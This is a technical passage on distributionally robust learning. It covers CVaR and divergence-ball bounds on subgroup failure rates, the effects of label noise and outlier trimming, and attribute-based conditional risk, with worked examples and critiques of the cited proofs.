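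| Kullback–Leibler ball | log(1/α) | 84% | 12.1 | 43% |
| Total variation ball | 1 − α | 94% | 13.0 | 90% |

CVaR caps the density ratio at 10 for every case, so 100 requests can carry at most 1% of the weight. The other three divergences limit only the average of f(ratio) over all cases. A large ratio on a very small set adds little to that average, and the slower f grows, the less it adds. For chi-square, f grows with the square of the ratio; for Kullback–Leibler, only slightly faster than the ratio; and for total variation, in proportion to it.

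As mixture components, the extra distributions are subgroups smaller than α with uneven membership. The worst distribution in the chi-square ball gives each failed request about 16 times its usual weight and each successful one about 0.4 times. Because its largest weight ratio is 16, it is a subgroup of mass 1/16, or about 6%. An operator who promised to protect only groups of at least 10% has no reason to count this subgroup, and including it raises the limit from 38% to 61%.

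### The radius (1/α − 1)² and the missing half

Hashimoto and colleagues, who brought the chi-square ball to this problem, use a radius of (1/α − 1)² instead of 1/α − 1. At α = 10%, the radius is 81 instead of 9. Their proof replaces (r − 1)² with (1/α − 1)² in every case, although the ratio r can equal 1/α in at most a share α of cases.

A ball of radius 81 is the covering ball for groups of mass 1/82, or about 1.2%, so it covers much smaller groups than the developer intended. In the running example, this makes the bound useless. The 3,800 failed requests form a group of mass 3.8% with a divergence of about 25, which is outside the intended covering ball but well inside the larger one, so the worst-case failure rate over the larger ball is 100%.

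For α above one half, the formula instead gives a radius that is too small. Suppose a group makes up 80% of the population and every member has a loss of 1, while everyone else has a loss of 0. The density ratio is 1.25 on members and 0 on the rest, so the group's divergence is 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25. This equals 1/α − 1, but the formula gives (1/α − 1)² = 0.0625. The worst-case risk at that smaller radius is 0.8 + √(0.0625 × 0.16) = 0.9, which is below the group's loss of 1. The step in the proof fails for non-members because the squared difference between their density ratio and 1 is 1, not 0.0625.

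Zhai and colleagues extend the same argument to the whole Cressie–Read family, with a radius of f_k(1/α), and their proof has the same gap. The proof relies on f_k increasing for ratios above 1, but f_k also increases as the ratio falls from 1 to 0.

This gap rarely matters in practice. Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius from the smallest group's share of the population, α, which is at most one half when the population divides into two or more separate groups. Then (1/α − 1)² is at least as large as the covering radius, so the guarantee is valid, if loose.

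A second discrepancy arises because Duchi and Namkoong, like Zhai and colleagues, put a factor of one half in front of the chi-square divergence, and Hashimoto and colleagues do not. The constant in the dual formula is √(1 + 2ρ) if the radius ρ is measured with the halved divergence and √(1 + ρ) if it is measured with the unhalved one, so both conventions give √10, or about 3.2, at the covering radius for α = 10%.

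Hashimoto and colleagues state the constant as √(1 + 2(1/α − 1)²), which uses the formula for a halved divergence without halving the radius. At α = 10% this gives 12.8 instead of √82, or about 9.1. Zhai and colleagues halve both the divergence and the radius, which gives the correct constant. The mistake makes the bound looser, but it is still valid for the intended ball. It also has little effect on training, because Hashimoto and colleagues suggest tuning the threshold η directly. For a fixed η they minimise E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²], which doesn't contain the constant.

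### Coherent risk measures

Finance has a general theory that covers all these quantities. A *risk measure* turns a whole distribution of losses into a single number. Pichler and Schlotter list the four conditions, proposed by Artzner and others in 1999, that make a risk measure *coherent*. Adding a fixed amount to every loss must raise the measure by that amount. Multiplying every loss by a positive number must multiply the measure by that number. If one model's loss is never higher than another's, its measure must not be higher. The measure of the sum of two losses must not exceed the sum of their measures.

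The quantile fails the last condition. Suppose a voice assistant mishears 8% of requests and gives a wrong answer to a different 8%, and each error is a loss of 1. The 90th percentile of each component's loss is 0, but 16% of requests have an error, so the 90th percentile of the combined loss is 1. An operator who checked only the two separate quantiles would miss the problem. The CVaR at 10% meets the condition in this example, since it is 0.8 for each component and 1 for the combined loss, which is less than the sum of 1.6.

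The worst-case average over any fixed set of distributions meets all four conditions. It meets the last because the distribution that is worst for the combined loss gives each component an average no higher than that component's own worst case. Conversely, Freddy Delbaen proved a theorem, which Pichler and Schlotter build on, that coherent measures are worst-case averages over a set of distributions, under some technical conditions. Since every ball gives a coherent measure, coherence doesn't help in choosing between balls.

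### A divergence ball as a mixture of CVaRs

The balls share one more property. An f-divergence depends on how large the density ratios are but not on which cases have them, so (as long as cases can be subdivided) two models with the same distribution of losses have the same worst-case risk, even if they fail on different people. *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations* (2012) calls this *law invariance*. *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020) uses it to show that the worst-case risk over a divergence ball has a *Kusuoka representation*:

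R_f = sup over μ in M of ∫ CVaR_a dμ(a).

Here μ is a probability distribution over levels a between 0 and 1, and M is a set of such distributions that depends on the ball. Each μ in M gives a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, and the risk is the highest of these averages.

The worst distribution always gives higher losses at least as much weight as lower ones. One can build any such pattern of weights by stacking layers, each of which spreads its weight evenly over the worst share a of cases, and each layer is a CVaR. For the service, the chi-square ball gives successful requests a ratio of 0.404 and failed ones a ratio of 16.1. This is the same as taking 40.4% of the ordinary average loss and 59.6% of the CVaR at 3.8%:

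0.404 × 0.038 + 0.596 × 1 ≈ 0.61.

Pichler and Schlotter describe the set M explicitly for the Rényi balls. For chi-square, a mixture is allowed if the average square of the density ratio it produces is at most 1/α. The mixture above reaches this limit, since 0.038 × 16.1² + 0.962 × 0.404² is about 10.

Duchi and Namkoong interpret the representation as drawing a subgroup size at random and then measuring the loss of the worst subgroup of that size. They add that connecting the ball precisely to one subgroup size "is challenging". The covering radius provides part of that connection by identifying the smallest α for which the ball contains every subgroup. But no single α reproduces the ball's worst-case risk for every model, and the matching α is smaller when failures are rarer. With a failure rate of 3.8%, the chi-square bound is 61%, which equals the CVaR at an α of about 6.2%. With a failure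 rate of 0.1%, the bound for the same ball is about 9.6%, which equals the CVaR at an α of about 1%.

Even one fixed mixture cannot, in general, match a divergence ball's worst case. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) explains that, under a mild technical condition, fixed mixtures are the law-invariant coherent measures with an additivity property. When two losses rise and fall together across cases, the measure of their sum equals the sum of their measures. A chi-square ball lacks this property because its worst distribution depends on the shape of the losses. *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (Delbaen, 2015) shows that the entropic value-at-risk has a best one-sided approximation among measures with the property. The two agree on pass-or-fail losses but can differ when losses take more than two values.

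### Reasons to use another ball

If the only goal is to bound the loss of every subgroup of mass at least α, CVaR is the best choice because it is the lowest bound that holds for all of them. Choosing another ball has to be justified by a different goal.

Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler balls reward improvements that CVaR ignores. At α = 20%, the CVaR of the ten losses is 11, the average of 14 and 8. Cutting the loss of 5 to 0 would not change it, and neither would changing the top two losses to 11 and 11. Both changes lower the chi-square risk, although it still ignores losses below its own threshold, which is just under 4 here. The Kullback–Leibler ball gives every case some weight, so any improvement counts. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, call a version of this property strong monotonicity and note that CVaR lacks it.

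Other balls can also be easier to compute with than CVaR's. Hashimoto and colleagues chose chi-square because it is straightforward to optimise and did better than other f-divergence balls in their experiments. Duchi and Namkoong observe that for finite k above 1, the worst distribution on a sample is unique unless all the losses are equal, so the risk is differentiable when the loss is, whereas CVaR can have several worst distributions when losses tie at the quantile. Ahmadi-Javid shows that some optimisation problems that are intractable with CVaR can be solved efficiently with the entropic value-at-risk. The entropic value-at-risk uses the average of an exponential of the loss, which is easier to compute for a sum of independent losses because it is the product of the averages for each loss.

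These are reasons to train with another ball, but a developer doesn't have to certify the finished model with the same ball. Someone who trained with chi-square can still compute the model's CVaR and promise that lower limit.

Someone who knows only the mean and variance of a model's loss can use the variance formula to bound the loss of every subgroup of mass α. No tighter bound is possible from those two numbers, because the bound is attained when the loss takes two values and the higher one occurs on exactly a share α of cases.

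Finally, the extra distributions may be ones that the developer wants to cover. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a thesis, treats the limit on the divergence as prior knowledge about the distribution that the model will face. Suppose a developer expects some context to grow from 1% of requests to 20%, with the other requests keeping their relative proportions. As shown earlier, this distribution counts as a subgroup of mass 5% but not 10%, so CVaR at α = 10% doesn't cover it, while the chi-square ball of radius 9 does. Lowering α to 5% would cover it too, but would give the service a limit of 76%, compared with 61% from chi-square. So when a developer fears large growth in a few small contexts but expects the overall change to be moderate, chi-square can give the tighter guarantee. Duchi and Namkoong regard the general choice of divergence and radius as an open question.

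## When does the bound say nothing useful?

For pass-or-fail losses, as shown earlier, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is min(1, p/α), where p is the overall failure rate. The bound is correct, but for a given α it depends only on p, so it contains no information about who suffers the failures. Graded losses can avoid this problem, but the highest losses may come from wrong labels or bad luck, in which case the "worst subgroup" is a collection of people with nothing in common.

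### Pass-or-fail losses rank models by their average

Suppose the operator can choose between three models for the service, whose unrecorded minority is a tenth of its users.

| Model | Majority's failure rate | Minority's failure rate | Overall rate | Bound at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 38% |
| B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 38% |
| C | 0% | 30% | 3.0% | 30% |

Models A and B have the same bound, although A fails the minority ten times as often as the majority and B fails both groups equally often. Model C has the lowest bound but fails the minority most often. Once p reaches α, the bound is 100% for every model and can no longer be used to rank them. At α = 10%, a model that fails on 10% of requests has the same bound as one that fails on 60%.

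*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that if every candidate model is deterministic (it always gives the same answer to the same input), any model with the lowest average failure rate also has the lowest CVaR. If that lowest rate is below α, any model with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest average failure rate, so minimizing either one in training gives exactly the same set of best models.

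Changing the divergence doesn't help. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for f-divergence balls. Under a pass-or-fail loss, a model whose worst-case risk is below 1 has a lower worst-case risk than another model exactly when it has a lower failure rate. If a model's worst-case risk is 1, so is that of every model that fails at least as often.

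The proof first shows that the worst distribution can be taken to have only two density ratios, one for all failures and one for all successes. For any distribution in the ball, replacing the ratios within each set by their average leaves the expected loss unchanged and, because f is convex, does not increase the divergence. The worst-case risk therefore depends on the model only through p.

The bound also increases with the failure rate p. Let s < 1 be the total weight that the worst distribution puts on failures, and suppose the failure rate rises from p to p′. If p′ < s, putting weight s on failures now requires density ratios closer to 1 (s/p′ for failures and (1 − s)/(1 − p′) for successes). The divergence then falls below the radius, so a distribution in the ball can put more than s on failures. If p′ ≥ s, the unweighted data already have a failure rate of at least s, and a positive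 radius allows a higher one.

In practice, a developer who chooses a training setting by its worst-case failure rate on held-out data will choose the setting with the lowest average failure rate. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that their bound can be loose for this kind of loss. They consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes classifiers, such as those for loans or admissions, because the minorities it implicitly protects may differ from the demographic groups known to face bias.

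### Does a smoother training loss escape?

Developers rarely train on pass-or-fail losses because these change in jumps and so give no useful gradient. They use a smooth surrogate instead, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. Hu and colleagues' two theorems about worst-case training with surrogates are both weaker than the collapse result for pass-or-fail losses.

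The first assumes that the developer knows the true data distribution and can choose any function as the model. It also requires f to be differentiable and the surrogate to be classification-calibrated, which means that minimising its average over all functions leads to the most probable label for each input. The surrogate must also depend only on the margin or treat all classes alike. Under these conditions, worst-case training also picks the most probable label, at least for inputs to which the worst distribution gives weight. Suppose it picked the less probable of two labels for some input. The worst distribution would have to make that label the more probable one. But the model has a lower loss on the label it picks, so moving weight back to the other label would raise the expected loss and bring the distribution closer to P, which contradicts the assumption that the distribution was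 the worst one.

This result does little to weaken the argument for worst-case training. A model that can give any answer to any input can pick the most probable label for each one without making trade-offs between people. It therefore already minimises the failure rate of every group defined by its inputs. Worst-case training matters when a limited model has to compromise between groups, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

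The second theorem does cover limited models and finite data, for models with a single real-valued output. Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of worst-case training (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary average-loss training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss's gradient is the original gradient multiplied by a non-decreasing function of the original loss. For example, the Kullback–Leibler ball weights each case by e^(tℓ), where ℓ is the loss. If t is 1 and ℓ is the logistic loss at margin m, that weight is 1 + e^(−m), and worst-case training minimises the average of the exponential loss e^(−m).

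Under a mild condition the steeper loss is still classification-calibrated, and Hu and colleagues conclude that worst-case training has the same ideal classifier as ordinary training but is more sensitive to outliers. But the theorem does not show that the two methods produce the same model. The shape of the steeper loss depends on the data and on the solution itself, and two losses with the same ideal classifier can still give a linear model different boundaries. Hu and colleagues also grant that in regression, where developers train and test with the same graded loss, the steeper loss may provide real robustness.

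Their experiments support the warning about outliers. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5. Worst-case training had a higher average error than ordinary training on all eight, by between 0.1 and 5.6 percentage points. Because the worst-case error rate follows the average one, worst-case training did no better even on worst-case error when they counted mistakes instead of surrogate losses. They propose having the developer sort the training cases into categories and reweighting only whole categories, which gives up on protecting groups that nobody has listed.

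### Randomised models

The collapse depends on each case having a loss of exactly 0 or 1. A randomised model, which picks one of several models at random for each request, can have an expected loss between 0 and 1 on a case. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five models, each 90% accurate, with at least four right on every case. Choosing among them at random still gives an average failure rate of 10%, but half the cases have an expected loss of 0.2 and the rest have 0. The CVaR at 10% is therefore 0.2, whereas each model alone has a CVaR of 1. Zhai and colleagues also prove that a randomised model never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average.

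A majority vote of the five models would be deterministic and always right, so the example doesn't show a benefit of randomising over voting. Randomising does better than voting on cases that most of the models get wrong. If only two of the five are right on a case, a vote always fails, while a randomly chosen model fails 60% of the time.

To build such a mixture, the boosting paper trains a series of models, each with extra weight on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and then finds the mixing probabilities that minimise CVaR. This improves the tail but lowers accuracy on the majority. A rejected credit-card applicant could also game the randomness by reapplying until approved. The guarantee covers only groups fixed before the random choice. After that choice, 10% of the answers are still wrong, and the people who received them form a group with a failure rate of 100%.

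### When the highest losses are noise

Suppose a model is always right, but a random 10% of the test labels are wrong. The measured loss is 1 on those cases and 0 on the rest, so the bound at α = 10% is 100%. But any real group has a measured failure rate of about 10% and a true rate of zero.

A second model gets every case wrong for one minority of 10% and every other case right. With two possible labels, its measured failure rate is 90% in the minority and 10% elsewhere, or 18% overall. Its bound is also 100%, so the guarantee is the same for a perfect model as for one that fails an entire minority.

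Label errors can be partly corrected for when the loss is pass-or-fail, because the bound then depends only on the average. If labels are wrong at a known rate ν, independently of everything else, a true failure rate of p produces a measured rate of ν + p(1 − 2ν). The evaluator can solve for p and divide by α to get a corrected bound, which is 0% for the perfect model and 100% for the other one. The correction fails if labellers make more mistakes on some groups than on others.

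Noise can do more harm in training. Suppose there are two labels, the input fully determines the true one, and a random 10% of training labels are wrong. A model that gives probability q to the true label has a logarithmic loss of −log q on correctly labelled cases and −log(1 − q) on mislabelled ones. Ordinary training leads to q = 0.9. With CVaR at α = 10%, the mislabelled cases are the worst tenth whenever q is above one half, and their loss falls only if q is lowered. Below one half, the worst tenth are correctly labelled cases, whose loss falls as q rises. The best choice is therefore q = 0.5, which gives both labels equal probability on every input. The same is true for every α up to 20%, twice the noise rate.

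The same arithmetic applies when every label is correct. If every patient has a 10% chance of a complication that no recorded feature predicts, the patients who suffer one take the place of the mislabelled cases. A better model could not have served them as a group, because they differ from the other patients only by chance.

### Automated graders

The same problem arises when a language model grades another model's answers, because the grader's own mistakes enter the loss. Suppose that, in the running example, the grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. It then reports a failure rate of

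0.962 × 0.05 + 0.038 × 0.9 ≈ 8.2%,

and the bound at α = 10% rises from 38% to 82%. About 58% of the reported failures are the grader's errors. An operator who looked for a pattern in the worst tenth of requests would mostly be studying the grader.

Wrongly passed answers are more dangerous because they can make the bound false. Suppose the grader cannot read the minority's dialect well and passes all 2,000 of the minority's failed requests. The reported failure rate is then 1.8% and the bound is 18%, which is below the minority's true rate of 20%. To detect this, the operator would have to check a sample of the passed answers by hand, since checking only the reported failures would not reveal it.

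### Removing the worst cases

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues attribute the poor results of worst-case training to outliers. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training cases. They trained a small neural network separately on the average loss, CVaR and the chi-square risk, and measured accuracy overall and in the worst of four overlapping groups (white people, people of other races, men and women). Both worst-case methods had lower accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The optimiser was working, since both methods' training and test losses fell steadily.

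The researchers then trained a model on the average loss, deleted the 200 cases with the highest losses, and repeated the process with a new model. After five rounds they had removed 1,000 cases. On the remaining 4,049, the worst-case methods became stable and, by Zhai's later account, did better than ordinary training. Finally, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, but the worst-case methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

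The label-flipping step is the stronger evidence, because the experimenters knew what noise they had added. The deletion step removed a fifth of the data, and nobody checked whether those records were wrong. Ordinary training is only about 69% accurate on COMPAS, so many of the deleted cases may have been correct records of people with unexpected outcomes. The experiment shows that high-loss cases disrupt worst-case training on this dataset, but not that those cases were errors.

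The proposed remedy, also called DORO, assumes that the training data are a mixture

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃,

where P is the clean distribution and P̃ can be anything. It ignores the share ε of cases with the highest losses and computes the worst-case risk on the rest. In training, the algorithm sorts each small batch by loss, drops the top share ε, and takes a gradient step on the worst-case risk of the others. For the ten losses used earlier (14, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0), setting ε to 10% removes the 14. The worst quarter of the remaining nine cases has an average loss of (8 + 5 + 0.25 × 4)/2.25, or about 6.2, compared with 9.8 before.

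The mixture equation also defines a subgroup, so the outliers P̃ are themselves a subgroup of mass ε. The method leaves the worst subgroup of that mass unprotected in order to protect the next worst, and whether this is sensible depends on who is in the unprotected subgroup.

In the running example, discarding the worst 1% of requests removes 1,000 failures and leaves 2,800 among 99,000 requests. The CVaR at 10% is then about 28%, still above the minority's true failure rate of 20%. Discarding 2% lowers the CVaR to about 18%, which no longer bounds the minority's rate. Discarding 3.8% removes every failure and lowers the CVaR to zero.

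Zhai and colleagues do prove a guarantee for clean groups of mass at least α. A group's expected loss is at most the larger of two numbers: three times the trimmed CVaR, and

(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss under P. This can be very weak. For a service with a clean failure rate of 3.8%, σ is at least 0.195. With α = 10% and ε = 1%, the second number is at least 59%, which is worse than the 38% that follows from the clean failure rate alone.

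*DORO* also proves that no method can fully solve the problem from the contaminated data alone. In a simplified version of its example, one model has a loss of 1 on 5% of the cases and 0 on the rest, and a second model has a loss of 0.25 on every case. If the 5% are real people, the first model's CVaR at 10% is 0.5, so the second model is better. If they are junk data, the first model is perfect. The data look the same either way, so any rule for choosing between the models is wrong by 0.25 in one of the two situations. Hashimoto and colleagues had asked whether an algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. *DORO* concludes that one can, but its lower bound limits how well.

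This mistake is possible with real datasets. CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, has 269,038 training examples. The researchers' best setting for CVaR training on it discarded 1% of each batch, or about 2,700 comments in a full pass. The smallest of their 16 groups, toxic comments that mention less common religions, has 1,003. The method could have discarded that entire group, although the paper doesn't report which comments it dropped.

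On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group peaked when the discarded share was 0.5%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that this is roughly the dataset's true noise level. But the smallest group, blond men, makes up 0.85% of the training data, so accuracy could also have fallen beyond that point because larger cuts removed real members of small groups. The researchers used group labels in the validation data to find the best share, and a developer with unlabelled groups doesn't have those. A developer could instead have people recheck the labels of the highest-loss cases, which would correct many errors without discarding any of them.

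### When the bound is nearly tight

Hashimoto and colleagues reply that the bound is much tighter when losses vary more between groups than within them. Suppose the service is a speech recogniser, and each user's loss is the share of their words it gets wrong. If this is 2% for everyone in the majority and 20% for everyone in the minority, the average is 3.8%, as before. But the worst tenth of users is now exactly the minority, so the CVaR at 10% is 20% instead of 38%. The chi-square bound is also 20%.

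Some variation within groups doesn't loosen the CVaR bound, as long as the groups' losses don't overlap. If half of the minority has a loss of 10% and the other half 30%, while the majority is split between 0% and 4%, the CVaR is still 20%, the minority's average loss. The chi-square bound rises, but to no more than about 23%.

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which one number is chosen for two groups, a majority centred near −1 and a minority, 10% of the people, centred near 1. Each person's loss is their distance from the chosen number. Minimising the average loss gives a number close to −1. Minimising the chi-square risk gives one close to 0, about equally far from both groups, and the bound there is close to the worse-off group's actual loss. They also describe the opposite case, in which a group that does well on average contains a small share of very high losses.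 Worst-case training then focuses on the losses of people whose group was already well served.

An operator without group labels cannot tell which of these situations applies, because both can produce the same distribution of losses. But the operator can sometimes choose a loss that makes the favourable one more likely. If each user makes 100 requests instead of one, the operator can use each user's failure rate as the loss. When everyone in a group has the same chance of failure on each request, majority users will have rates of about 2%, give or take 1.4 points, and minority users about 20%, give or take 4. The two ranges barely overlap, so the worst tenth of users is almost entirely the minority, and the bound falls from 38% to little more than 20%.

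## Can the subgroups be restricted to recognisable people or contexts?

The minimum-mass promise covers every subgroup that makes up a tenth of the data, even one consisting mostly of failures with nothing else in common. Li and colleagues exclude such subgroups by letting membership depend only on chosen attributes Z, such as age, language or region. The worst-case risk is then the CVaR of the *conditional risk*, the expected loss among cases with the same attributes. In the running example, the bound at α = 10% falls from 38% to 20% if Z identifies the failing tenth of users. If it doesn't, the bound can fall below 20% and no longer protect those users.

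### Averaging before taking the tail

Write μ(Z) = E_P[ℓ | Z] for the conditional risk and P_Z for the distribution of attributes in the data. A subgroup of mass at least α is now a distribution Q_Z that makes up at least a share α of P_Z. Such a subgroup can favour some profiles (combinations of attribute values) over others, but within a profile it must take successes and failures in their usual proportions. Its expected loss is therefore the average of μ(Z) under Q_Z. Finding the worst subgroup is the same problem as before, with μ(Z) in place of the loss:

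W_α = min over η of { η + E_P[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α }.

Every subgroup of this kind is also a subgroup in the earlier sense, so W_α can never exceed the CVaR of the raw loss. The difference comes from variation within profiles. For any threshold η,

(μ(Z) − η)₊ ≤ E_P[(ℓ − η)₊ | Z],

because on the left, low losses in a profile offset high ones, while on the right, losses below η count as zero. Pure noise therefore raises the raw-loss bound much more than W_α. For example, when a random 10% of test labels are wrong, a perfect model has a raw-loss bound of 100% at α = 10%. Its measured conditional risk is 10% in every profile, so W_α is 10%.

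Averaging within profiles also means the bound can differ between models with the same overall failure rate. With pass-or-fail losses, the raw-loss bound is always the same for such models. The table shows the three models from the earlier comparison, now with attributes that reveal the minority.

| Model | Majority's failure rate | Minority's failure rate | Raw-loss bound, α = 10% | Bound given Z, α = 10% |
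|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 38% | 20% |
| B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 38% | 3.8% |
| C | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The bound given Z ranks B first and C last, whereas the raw-loss bound ranks C first.

The certificate of robustness α*, the smallest mass at which the worst subgroup's failure rate is within a given limit, also improves. With a limit of 5%, α* for model A falls from 76% to 60%. With a limit of 20%, it falls from 19% to zero, because no profile has a failure rate above 20%.

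Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, distinguish three ways to take the tail: over all losses, within a single instance, or over the expected risks of instances or subgroups. For model A at α = 10%, the first gives 38%. The second measures how badly a single request could turn out by chance, and gives 20% for a majority request and 100% for a minority one. The third gives 20%. Löhr and colleagues want to avoid catastrophic individual decisions, so they take the tail over all losses. An operator who wants to know whether some kind of user is badly served needs the tail over expected risks.

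*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* limits the CVaR, taken over tasks, of the absolute change in an agent's value on a task when the agent revises itself. A limit of δ on the average change alone would allow a change of up to δ/w on a set of tasks with probability w.

### Harms that the attributes do not record

Suppose the operator uses phone type as Z, and the tenth of users with a 20% failure rate is spread evenly over the types. Every type then has a failure rate of 3.8%, so W_α is 3.8% at every α. This is a correct upper limit for every group defined by phone type, but it doesn't hold for that tenth of users, because phone type doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

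Partly informative attributes can mislead in the same way. Suppose a language setting picks out 10,000 of the 100,000 users, and 7,000 of those belong to the minority. The failure rate is 14.6% among these 10,000 users and 2.6% among the rest, so the bound at α = 10% is 14.6%. An operator who took this as a limit for the minority would underestimate its failure rate by more than five percentage points.

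Adding an attribute can raise W_α but cannot lower it. If the attributes determine each loss exactly, as the full input and correct answer do for a deterministic model, the bound equals the CVaR of the raw loss. An operator can therefore make a model look safer by leaving attributes out, so a published bound means little without the list of attributes.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, express the missing information as a single number. Let C stand for everything relevant that nobody recorded. They assume that learning C would never change the conditional risk by more than δ:

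| E[ℓ | Z] − E[ℓ | Z, C] | ≤ δ.

Any subgroup of mass at least α that depends on both Z and C then has an expected loss of at most W_α + δ. With phone type as the only attribute, δ is 16.2 points (20% − 3.8%), and the limit is 20% again. The data do not record C, so the operator cannot estimate δ from them and has to assume a value. Duchi and colleagues give the example of using the type of crime someone committed to predict whether they will reoffend. People of different races who committed the same type of crime may differ in income or in where they live, and so in their chance of reoffending. A δ of zero is more plausible when annotators label the data using only the recorded input.

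### Training when the conditional risk is unknown

Duchi and colleagues train a model to minimise W_α, which they call marginal distributionally robust optimisation. (They write X for the attributes, which can be all of the model's inputs or only some of them.)

They use a small regression problem to show why the raw loss is a poor training target. A minority of 15% has negative inputs and no noise, while the majority has positive inputs and very noisy outcomes. Apart from the noise, the outcome in both groups is the absolute value of the input, but the model must be a straight line through the origin. Training on the average error gives a slope of 1, which fits the majority and leaves average errors of 1 for the minority and about 0.8 for the majority. A slope of about 0.63 would bring both errors to about 0.82, at little loss to the majority. But the raw-loss CVaR gives most weight to the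 majority's noisiest points, which no line can fit, so it overstates the worst group's loss. The conditional risk averages this noise out.

In practice, nobody observes the conditional risk. If a developer can collect m labels for each of n inputs, averaging over each input's labels gives an estimate of W_α whose error shrinks in proportion to the larger of 1/√m and 1/√n. This is possible when annotators can label the same sentence many times, but a patient has only one outcome, and there may be no other patient with the same attributes.

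Duchi and colleagues avoid repeated labels by rewriting the tail term as a search over membership rules:

E_P[(μ(Z) − η)₊] = max over h of E_P[h(Z)(ℓ − η)],

where h(Z) lies between 0 and 1. The best rule includes exactly the profiles whose conditional risk is above η. The right-hand side contains only observed losses, so a developer can estimate it for any given h. But if every case in the sample has a different profile, an unrestricted h can pick out the individual cases with high losses, and the estimate becomes the raw-loss CVaR again.

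The method therefore requires h to be smooth, so that people with similar attributes have similar degrees of membership. Restricting h in this way can miss part of the worst subgroup and make the estimate too low. To obtain an upper bound, Duchi and colleagues replace the tail average with a higher power, for some p between 1 and 2:

min over η of { η + E_P[(μ(Z) − η)₊^p]^(1/p) / α }.

This is never below W_α. (It is looser than it needs to be: by the earlier argument for divergence balls, a factor of 1/α^(1/p) would be enough in place of 1/α.)

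For p = 2, and leaving out a small floor term, the training objective on n cases is the minimum over η and over non-negative numbers B_ij of

η + (1/α) × { [ (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − η)₊² ]^(1/2) + (λ/n²) Σᵢⱼ ‖Zᵢ − Zⱼ‖ B_ij },

where sᵢ = ℓᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ (B_ij − B_ji).

B_ij is the amount of loss moved from case i to case j, with a penalty that grows with the distance between their attributes. An isolated failure among successes adds little to the objective, because its loss can be spread over its neighbours with little penalty. The loss from a cluster of failures stays where it is, because nearby cases have high losses too. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is zero, loss spreads evenly over all cases and the method becomes ordinary average-loss training. A very large λ stops any loss from moving, so the method becomes worst-case training on the raw loss.

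The guarantee assumes that losses are bounded and that both the loss and the conditional risk change gradually with the attributes. It also assumes that people with the same attributes have the same distribution of outcomes whichever subgroup they belong to. Then, with high probability, the trained model's worst subgroup risk is at most the best achievable value of the upper bound plus a term of order n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)), where d is the number of attributes. For ten attributes and p = 2, this term is of order n^(−1/11), so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues consider this rate pessimistic. They show that their estimate is an upper limit on the true value up to an error of order n^(−1/4), a rate that doesn't depend on d.

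### Results of the training method

In simulations based on the same kind of regression problem, with one to ten attributes, the method did substantially better on the worst 5% of the population than average-loss training or raw-loss worst-case training once there were about 500 cases. With 50 attributes, it needed more than 1,000 cases to beat both.

The first test on real data used word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Because each pair had several ratings, the researchers could measure error against the average rating instead of a single noisy one. All the methods had a low average error, but on the hardest 5% or so of pairs, average-loss training did little better than guessing. Raw-loss worst-case training cut that error by nearly half, and the attribute-based method cut it further. This is good evidence for the method, because the evaluation measured almost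 the same quantity that the theory describes.

The test on the COMPAS reoffending dataset is closer to the original purpose of protecting demographic groups. The researchers trained linear classifiers with α = 40% and split the test data by seven attributes, one at a time. For each attribute, they recorded the error rate on the worse-off side.

| Training method | Change in worse-off side's error, six attributes | Change for "young" |
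|---|---|---|
| Raw loss, CVaR | 5.1 to 7.4 points higher | 1.2 points higher |
| Raw loss, p = 2 | 9.0 to 10.9 points higher | 4.0 points higher |
| Attribute-based, smoothness constant 0.01 | 0.7 to 2.4 points lower | 1.4 points higher |
| Attribute-based, smoothness constant 0.001 | 1.1 to 2.6 points lower | 0.4 points higher |

The changes are relative to average-loss training, which had an error of about 38% for the first six attributes and 44.6% for "young". The attribute-based method avoided the damage that raw-loss training did, but its gains were small. It did not reduce error on the split where average-loss training had the highest error, and the 0.4-point increase there is well within the reported uncertainty of 1.1 points.

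Both smoothness constants are small, and a constant of zero would have given ordinary average-loss training. The best results on this dataset therefore came from training that differed slightly from average-loss training.

### Evaluating a finished model

Training this way requires n² transport variables, or 100 million for 10,000 cases. Li and colleagues add that deep networks can fit their training data so closely that the training losses no longer show where the model is weak. They therefore leave the training method to the developer and estimate W_α for a finished model, using cases held out from training.

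They split the cases into two parts. On the first part they fit a second model, μ̂(Z), which predicts the loss from the attributes and can use any regression method. On the second part they average the highest predictions, using the same threshold formula as for CVaR. This gives a first estimate, but errors in the predictions affect it directly.

To remove most of this error, they mark the cases whose predicted risk is in the top share α and add

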